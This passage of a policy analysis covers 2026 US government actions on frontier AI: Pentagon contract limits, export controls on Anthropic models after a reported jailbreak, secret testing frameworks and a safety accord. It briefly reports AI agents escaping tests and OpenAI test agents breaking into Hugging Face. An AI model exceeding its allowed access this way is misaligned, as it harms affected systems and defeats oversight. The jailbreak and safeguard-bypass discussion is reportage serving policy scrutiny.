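Anthropic wanted two bans that would apply whatever the law allowed, while OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes and tied most of its limits to existing law and policy. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, said that OpenAI and xAI had agreed to the compromise that Anthropic rejected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. Anthropic had complained that the wording of the Pentagon's final offer would let it ignore the safeguards at will. If Lewin was right, the same complaint applies to the agreement OpenAI first signed.

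Critics say a promise to obey the law adds little, since the Pentagon must obey it anyway and can change its own policies. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen its limits. The published wording supports this well for Directive 3000.09, which it cites by date, but less well for the surveillance clause, which refers to "applicable laws" and "applicable DoD directives" without a date. Other parts of the contract may specify one, but OpenAI published only an excerpt.

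The March addition partly addresses the charge, because it bars the monitoring of Americans with purchased data that most worried Amodei. If such monitoring is otherwise lawful, the Pentagon accepted a limit beyond the law the day before it designated Anthropic. The word "intentionally" still leaves room for dispute, for example over a search aimed at foreigners that also collects a lot of information about Americans.

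OpenAI argues that the weapons limit is secure because a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, and the contract allows only cloud use. This is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but a connected drone could take orders from a model in a data centre. For connected weapons, the limit therefore depends on OpenAI's filters, its staff and how the parties interpret the clause.

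These technical controls are probably a stronger check than anything Anthropic had over Claude Gov. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or block a request, whereas OpenAI says it can update filters and independently check that the Pentagon respects its red lines. OpenAI could also end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's two written bans because it feared giving a supplier a veto, then accepted a system that lets a supplier block requests as they arrive. It may have objected less to technical control than to a company claiming the right to forbid a lawful use.

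However, OpenAI keeps full discretion over its filters, so it could also relax them under pressure from a large customer. The public would struggle to find out, because the work is classified and the cleared staff cannot discuss it freely.

The lawful-use term permits cyber work ranging from searching the Pentagon's own code to attacking a foreign network. The filters may be the greater obstacle. OpenAI refuses to supply the Pentagon with models that have no safeguards, and its ordinary safeguards block much of the exploit work that security testers do. A Pentagon team would probably need one of the Cyber models or looser filters for that work on a classified network. The published clauses do not mention either.

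### Other companies on classified networks

The Pentagon has classified-network agreements with eight companies other than Anthropic, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Lewin said the terms xAI and OpenAI accepted included agreed safety mechanisms as well as references to existing law, but he did not describe xAI's mechanisms. Hegseth's January memorandum required "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia probably accepted it too. It is less clear whether they kept any limits of their own.

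Their practical control also depends on what they supply. Microsoft and Amazon run cloud services for the government and can host other companies' models, in which case the model's maker may set the limits. Nvidia publishes some models for anyone to download. If the Pentagon runs one of those on its own machines, Nvidia cannot filter the requests or withdraw the model.

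## How the US government restricted access to Anthropic's models

In the contract dispute, the government wanted fewer limits on Claude than Anthropic did, but it wanted more limits on Mythos. In April 2026 the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access to the model. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone.

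### The White House's objection in April

The White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving Mythos to about 70 more companies and organisations, an administration official said on 29 April (Lowenkron and Anderson, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*). The plan would have brought the total to about 120. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve so many users without slowing the model down for the government.

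The fear of misuse had some basis, because a few people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos without permission on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic rejected the other reason, a shortage of computing capacity. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). But the company was considering a large fundraising round, partly to pay for running Mythos at scale, so capacity may have been tighter than the spokesperson implied. The worry about capacity was also odd for a government whose defence department was arguing in court that Anthropic's products were a danger to it.

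Anthropic negotiated, and later gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, which the administration approved. The company then told officials that it had added about 50 more, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of Chinese connections. Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked it to, according to a person close to the company. Other outlets identified the South Korean firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

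When Anthropic announced the expansion in June, it said it had worked closely with the US government for several weeks. But the additions had damaged officials' trust in the company. The NSA, which was using Mythos itself, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

### Amazon's report and the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing members on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that both are the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. A jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards) could therefore in principle give anyone the abilities Anthropic was reserving for vetted defenders.

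Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak and told the company. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

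Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reported that Sacks, who advises the president on technology, wrote on 13 June that Amodei had refused either to fix the jailbreak or to withdraw the model. In all three accounts, the government first asked for a shutdown and Anthropic did not agree to one.

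The formal order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including the company's own employees. By about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company apologised to customers and called the order a misunderstanding.

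### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence to export a particular item. The letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new rule normally requires. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

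The letter cited a regulation on exports that might serve military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The letter covered sending the models abroad, moving them between or within foreign countries, and "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology to foreigners in the United States. The law treats such a release as an export to the person's home country. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that Anthropic could apply for licences and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

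Typing a question into Fable probably does not count as an export, because the user sees an answer but not the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and that the rule on deemed exports excludes finished programs that people can run but not easily read. The military-intelligence regulation is also a poor fit for an order that covered every foreigner, and the letter did not specify which military use it was meant to prevent.

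Commerce might have argued that access could in effect transfer the technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the replies, a practice called distillation. Rozenshtein suggests that some replies might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build software for cyberattacks. But the letter restricted the models as a whole rather than particular replies. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it.

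The order was easiest to justify for Anthropic's foreign staff who worked directly with the model weights, but they may have included some of the people best able to repair the safeguards.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the law it cited, and whether it had tested other companies' models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that letters imposing such controls did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). A customer had sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls a week later, probably before any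 court could decide whether access to a model counts as an export.

### Why nationality is hard to check online

An online AI service may know only a user's email address, payment card and internet address, whereas an exporter of machine tools knows where it is shipping them and can ask who will use them. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that sign-up forms do not ask for nationality and that users can easily disguise their location with a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another country. An American could also pass the model's answers to a foreigner.

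Even a perfect location check would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. The rules treat permanent residents like citizens, so Anthropic would have needed to know users' immigration status as well as their nationality. Suppose ten security analysts at a hospital in Ohio share an account, and two of them are on temporary work visas. Only the other eight may use the model, but Anthropic can't tell which analyst sent a request.

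Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It could have built a system for checking documents, as banks do, but could not have done so in one evening. The suspension also gave officials the complete shutdown they had asked for that afternoon.

Nationality would have been easier to check for Mythos 5, because Anthropic had already vetted the organisations that used it. Those organisations could have confirmed which employees were eligible. When the government eventually restored Mythos 5, it took the simpler course of approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees.

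Restricting access by nationality also did not fit the stated danger. If a jailbreak made Fable useful to criminals, an American criminal could use it as easily as a foreign one. Commerce probably chose nationality because export law, which concerns foreigners, was the quickest power available.

### What defenders lost

The order was meant to keep a model from foreigners, but it also affected the US government. Kelley and DiMolfetta list the NSA, which was using the latest version of Mythos, among the users affected.

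The damage elsewhere is hard to measure. The new models had been available to defenders for only three days, so few defenders could have come to depend on them, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Members of Glasswing could presumably go back to Mythos Preview. Customers still had to change their plans. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, Jordan Rae Kelly, a former White House cyber official, expected some frustration at the delay.

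Many security specialists worried more about the precedent. On 14 June, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Nearly 150 people had signed it two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", the Associated Press reported. Many signatories regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits. They argued that it was dangerous to take strong tools from defenders without a good reason while adversaries were advancing quickly.

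According to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, these leaders and experts said the jailbreak had only enabled secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive ability. They also said users could get similar help from GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models or Kimi, an open-source Chinese model. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had asked to assess Amazon's report, agreed, saying the researchers had found flaws by asking questions that defenders normally ask.

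Anthropic later tested the claim and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws as Fable. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but Moussouris and Stamos reached similar conclusions.

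"Not uniquely good" is an awkward argument for defenders, because they lose little by switching if other models are as good. It is a better argument about attackers, who can also switch and don't have to obey the order. The phrase also fits the jailbreak better than it fits Mythos 5, which Anthropic still described on 30 June as more effective than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. This jailbreak did not release all of those abilities, but one that did would have been serious.

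### The government's case

Anthropic had warned for two months that Mythos was too dangerous to release, then released the same model to the public with filters. When a company that knew the product well reported a way to bypass them, officials could not tell within a day how much more the method might unlock. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor, but it had the most to lose from a recall. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

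Sacks said the jailbreak gave users something that worked as a cyber weapon, and that the administration had imposed the controls reluctantly. In July, Kessler denied that the decision was based on a phone call. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing institute. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government has not published an assessment that shows whether CAISI saw a serious danger on 12 June.

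One official also told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration, so that the government could strengthen its own defences first. At the time, the official did not think other companies' models had reached that level. Within two weeks, the White House asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

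The request to OpenAI weakens the suspicion that the June order was simply further punishment for Anthropic. Hegseth had encouraged that suspicion by welcoming the order as proof that the Pentagon was right to expel the company. But the government sent OpenAI a request before its release, while it issued Anthropic a legal order three days after a release that the company had told it about several times.

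Some reports connected the order to fears that a group linked to China might get access to Mythos. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that these reports rely on anonymous sources. Either those fears or the earlier quarrel over the Korean firm would explain the choice of export controls better than the jailbreak does.

### How the controls ended

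Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by 14 June, but the first talks ended two days later without a deal. On 26 June Lutnick allowed about 100 listed organisations to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained restricted.

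On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, the company agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. It also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the government's testers, and computing power for their research.

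Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and passes them to the less capable Opus 4.8. Moussouris had warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic accepted this trade-off to block behaviour that it described as routine defensive work.

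The two sides had argued partly because there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first measure. It might score higher on ease of use, since it mainly involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. A shared scale would help in future disputes, although the government could still disagree with a score.

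Anthropic was still not entirely free to choose its customers after the licence requirement ended, and it continued to coordinate with the government on which other US and foreign Glasswing members could have Mythos 5. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the supposedly voluntary process in the president's June executive order. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, therefore treats only the immediate crisis as over.

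### The reported request on encryption research

In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had asked AI companies to pause work on mathematics that could help break encryption. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected, though they had not broken encryption. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow this research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The request remains unconfirmed, and it is unclear whether all the companies complied. If the government did make the request, it went further than it had in June, because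 it tried to limit what the companies themselves could discover.

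## US rules for testing and adopting frontier models

President Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order disclaimed any power to license frontier models. He then issued a memorandum on 5 June on adopting the models for national security. In September six companies signed a safety accord with him. Congress had earlier passed a defence authorisation act with a short provision on testing.

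| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who checks | What it settles about permitted uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Federal agencies; companies take part by choice | The NSA director decides which models count | Nothing |
| National security memorandum, 5 June | The Pentagon, intelligence agencies and others with national security systems; companies only through contracts | Agency heads, who report exceptions to the White House | Suppliers may not be able to switch a system off, but contracts still set the permitted uses |
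| White House accord, 29 September | Nobody in law; six companies made promises | Company teams, hired auditors and board committees | Nothing |
| Defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, section 6603 | Intelligence agencies | Their chief AI officer sets the testing standards | Nothing |

Agencies have to follow the order and the memorandum, but outsiders cannot enforce either one in court, and a later president can revoke them.

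### What the executive order does for cyber defence

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) required the Pentagon, and the committee that oversees security for classified networks, to make cyber defence a priority within 30 days, but did not specify how. The order was more specific about CISA, which had to issue binding directives to civilian agencies, expand programmes that supply AI-enabled defensive tools, and help others, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get such tools, including frontier models "where appropriate". CISA issued its new patching deadlines eight days after the order.

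The order also created the clearinghouse that the White House launched in July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury leads it, with the NSA and CISA, and companies join voluntarily. It is meant to stop organisations from scanning the same software twice, confirm the flaws they find, and decide which patches should come first.

That is a sensible response to the backlog of unrepaired flaws, but the order did little to pay for repairs. It directed the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could go to applicants developing AI tools that detect vulnerabilities. The order's plan to hire more cybersecurity specialists is probably more useful, because agencies already have more findings than they can handle.

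### Which models the government tests

The testing programme applies to "covered frontier models", which the order defines by their cyber abilities. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and set the threshold for coverage. The NSA director decides which models are above it, after consulting CISA, the national cyber director and others.

A developer that takes part can ask whether its unfinished model is likely to count. It can give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two can choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, although many reports say they come before the public release. If Anthropic followed the order with a new Mythos model, the government would get it up to a month before the power companies and software makers in Anthropic's access programme.

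An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, Trump put off signing that version in late May after the industry and David Sacks objected. Ninety days would have given testers time for long simulated attacks, but defenders would have had to wait for a model that might be outdated within months.

The programme mostly formalised what the government was already doing. Forlini (2026) notes in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials had worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google had given them its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it.

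### An unpublished framework

The White House finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. The threshold is secret and the order classifies the benchmark, but it does not classify the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official who said that being unclassified did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone".

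Some of the contents leaked after officials went through the framework with companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". Models under review would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. These precautions are worthwhile because each extra copy of a model creates another opportunity for theft. Officials asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, presumably because tests of an early version may reveal little about the final one.

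Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Forlini reports. In September a coalition of groups asked the White House to publish the framework so that Congress could use it when writing its own rules (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

The benchmark is kept secret for good reason, since developers could train their models to score well on a published test, or badly to stay below the threshold. The reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear. An uninvited developer cannot tell whether its next model is covered, and a water utility cannot find out how to become a trusted partner.

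The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. On the day the White House told developers about the exclusion, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Testing before release would be most useful for open models, because nobody can recall them and users can train away their refusals. A company can withdraw a closed model or improve its filters after release, as Anthropic did with Fable. The exclusion spares small developers a burden, and the government can still download and test an open model once it is released, but by then attackers can download it too.

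### How voluntary the testing is

The order states that nothing in its testing section authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models. This limits only the powers given by that section. It did not stop the Commerce Department from using export law against Anthropic, and would not stop the department from doing so again.

A developer also cannot opt out of being designated, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA decides by "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". But the agency would struggle to test an unreleased model that its developer refused to hand over, so a developer could probably avoid the label until release. The order attaches no duties to the label, so any effect would come from elsewhere, for instance if officials cited it as a reason for export controls. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity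 Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, accordingly describes the order as voluntary "in form".

In December VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and sometimes delays their release. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but did not name them or explain how. These may include cases that are already public, such as Fable 5 and the limited first release of GPT-5.6. If there are others, companies have been accepting decisions that the order gives nobody the power to impose. They are free to accept them, but after June they know what may happen if they refuse.

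### The NSA as tester and user

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in Maryland in August that the agency was talking to the leading developers. "We want access to all the models," he said, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He did not name any companies or say whether the NSA had received an unreleased model. "Access" could mean using a company's online service, running a model on the agency's own machines, or testing one before release. His remarks did not show that the voluntary programme was fully running.

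Kosiba was talking about using the models as well as testing them, which creates a conflict of interest. Suppose the NSA gets a model 30 days before Microsoft does, and the model is much better than its predecessors at finding flaws in Windows. The agency's testers have to let the model look for real flaws to measure its ability, and some of those flaws would be useful against foreign networks. The agency then advises on how dangerous the model is and who should get it next. Each week of delay gives the agency longer to use the flaws before Microsoft can find and patch them.

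No public evidence shows that the NSA has done this. The order requires the framework to include rules on how the government may use a model during the review. Those rules may forbid the practice, but outsiders cannot check because the framework is secret. Kosiba promised that people would "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complies with the law, but he was speaking of surveillance law, which does not deal with this conflict.

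One reason to give the NSA the job is that, according to VandeHei, no other federal agency has both the technical skill and the staff to test the best models. People whose job is breaking into well-defended networks are also the best judges of whether a model can do it. The director has to consult CISA, which focuses on defence, but CISA cannot overrule the decision. Requiring the NSA to tell the software's maker about every flaw it finds during a test would remove much of the temptation and barely hinder the testing.

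### The Commerce Department's testers

CAISI, which is not an intelligence agency, also tests models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them. More large companies joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 pre-deployment model evaluations, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* noted that officials were not using these reviews to block releases.

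The June order does not name CAISI. It only requires the three lead agencies to consult the Commerce Department through CAISI's parent standards institute. CAISI has still stayed involved. It tested Fable's safeguards during the June dispute, and the companies told both CAISI and the NSA about their progress on encryption.

*CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, asked about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. If the reports are right, the loss mainly affects people without security clearances. The NSA will still have its own classified results, which the order lets the government share with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A state government or hospital choosing a security tool would have to rely more on the makers' own tests.

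### What the memorandum requires of agencies

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced earlier guidance that, in its words, had "hampered the pace of AI adoption". It applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that uses national security systems. These agencies must make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available" to their national security staff "without delay". They had until early October to change their buying procedures so they could quickly bring in new models from several vendors.

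How quickly agencies can adopt a new model depends on government-approved services and computing power as well as buying procedures. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July, but federal customers could not get it through the company's government-approved service until August. The memorandum also ordered a plan for more computing power by early September. That could ease the shortage of newer chips on classified networks, though building the data centres will take much longer.

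Its provisions on cyber defence mainly concern protecting AI systems, while the executive order covers using AI to protect networks. The NSA's AI Security Center and other agencies are to help willing companies guard their models against theft and distillation. They may share intelligence on threats, run joint exercises, help vet staff and improve security at data centres. By early October the agencies had to draft baseline security practices for AI systems, and the NSA and the director of national intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing them. Standard tests would help agencies compare different companies' models, which few agencies can now do themselves.

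### Suppliers' power over a deployed system

The memorandum's most important provision for companies limits their control over AI systems after delivery. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company has "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. They must also ensure that no company can materially change the system without the government's knowledge and approval.

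This turns Emil Michael's March argument against Anthropic into general policy. On a strict reading, though, it is a bigger problem for OpenAI, which runs the filters on the Pentagon's cloud service, than for Anthropic, which cannot alter Claude Gov after delivery. The government could answer that it knows about OpenAI's filters and has approved them. It is unclear whether that is enough, because "knowledge and approval" could qualify the whole sentence or only the part about changes.

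Trained refusals are another difficulty. A model that refuses to write an exploit has in a sense prevented a use, and the D.C. Circuit later treated such refusals as a reason to exclude Anthropic. But every leading company trains its models to refuse some requests, so if agencies read the sentence to cover refusals, they would have no frontier model left to adopt without delay.

Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with these policies. This includes work as a subcontractor. An agency may grant an exception of up to a year for purposes such as testing, sharing threat intelligence or meeting an urgent operational need. The head of the agency must report the exception to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. Finding and patching flaws could easily qualify. But a one-year limit is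 awkward for security teams, which have to build their procedures around a tool they may lose.

The memorandum does not contain the phrase "any lawful use". A contract that forbids some uses could still comply, because such a clause gives the supplier no technical means to stop them. Hegseth's January policy rules out these limits for the Pentagon's contracts in general, yet officials said in May that the NSA's classified contract with Anthropic would bar use on Americans' data. Both approaches seem compatible with the memorandum, which leaves the central question in the Anthropic dispute to whoever negotiates the next contract. The law firm Crowell, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expects the policies to become contract requirements, and those may be stricter.

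The memorandum forbids only surveillance that is "unauthorized or unlawful". In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, accuses it of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum does not restrict the legal purchases of Americans' data that worried Amodei. It does make commanders and agency heads, identified by office, responsible for obeying the law, which is clearer than leaving that responsibility between an agency and its supplier.

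### The September accord and its deadlines

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's term for AI, concerns how companies control their own models. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed it on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

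- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber risks, and keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The part about hacking followed incidents that year in which AI agents escaped from tests. Anthropic had reported four of them by September. These controls matter directly to any agency that lets an AI agent search its network.

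The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

It also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, of which Michael is a vice chair. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. Each also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, adds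 that the companies "aim" to have their board committees meet by the January deadline.

The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will check them against. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and Desai (2026), in *the giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules. But companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, who work under outside standards for that reason.

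Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the accord, although both have agreements to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. The accord also does not cover how companies deal with customers, so a company could meet every deadline whether it refused the Pentagon a particular use or allowed every use.

### What Congress has enacted

According to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 applies the intelligence agencies' AI policies to publicly available models that they host in classified settings. The act also requires the agencies' chief AI officer to set testing standards that take account of risk, and to ensure secure places for evaluating models. These duties bind the agencies even if a president revokes the June memorandum. The provision does not settle whether a supplier may restrict how agencies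 use its model.

Congress also controls the money for one of the memorandum's main projects, a test range where agencies could try AI systems on national security tasks before relying on them. The memorandum makes the range "subject to the availability of appropriations".

### Whether safeguards hinder defenders

In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Ondrejka (2026) argues that the government has promised its defenders the best models without making sure the models will help them. His example is the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents. The company's security team had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted AI to reconstruct the attack. The team had to show the model attack commands and malicious code, and the commercial models' safeguards blocked the analysis. It then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, and the analysis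 took hours instead of the usual days.

Ondrejka concludes that safeguards restrict only those who follow the rules, because attackers can use stolen accounts or unrestricted models while American defenders wait for approval and may end up relying on foreign technology. He is the technology chief of Onebrief, which sells planning software to the military, and he acknowledges that the company has a commercial interest in the access rules and test range he wants.

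He also accepts the main counterargument, that the filters exist because attackers need the same skills as defenders and that intruders can steal a verified defender's login. Michael himself said in June that companies had "a responsibility" to be careful about how people could turn their models into weapons (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). That is consistent with his demands on Anthropic only if the public and the military are subject to different limits.

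The Hugging Face case is also evidence for safeguards, since OpenAI had loosened the safety limits on the models that broke in. The team's trouble came from the default filters on services open to everyone. A responder with vetted access might have been able to use an American model, but defenders need to be approved, and to have tried the model on realistic attack data, before a break-in. CISA has been instructed to help hospitals and utilities get frontier models, and it could use that instruction to arrange approval and testing in advance, though the companies would still decide whom to approve.

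## Access for the United Kingdom, the European Union, NATO and other governments

A foreign government that wants to defend its networks with an American frontier model needs the developer's approval. During 2026 it also began to need approval from the US government, which barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in June and reportedly told companies in September to stop sharing new models with British testers.

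Most governments began the year with no access to such models. In April, Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre could review only what Anthropic had published about Mythos Preview, because the model was unavailable for independent testing, according to the agency's *National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) statement on Anthropic’s Mythos Preview model*.

### Britain's testers lose access and regain it

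Two British bodies need frontier models for different purposes. The AI Security Institute measures what new models can do. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helps protect the country's networks.

The institute tested Mythos Preview in April, when few other governments could. But no British law obliges a company to hand over a model. Britain relies on Anthropic for access and has no say in how the company builds, trains or releases Mythos, according to *AI hacking tools like Mythos can be 'net positive'*.

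Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that the company said the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to give others access.

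The US government may have played a larger part in this than Anthropic's statement suggested. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed a Telegraph report that in September the White House had ordered American companies to stop sharing their latest models with British safety officials. The White House reversed the order by 11 October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

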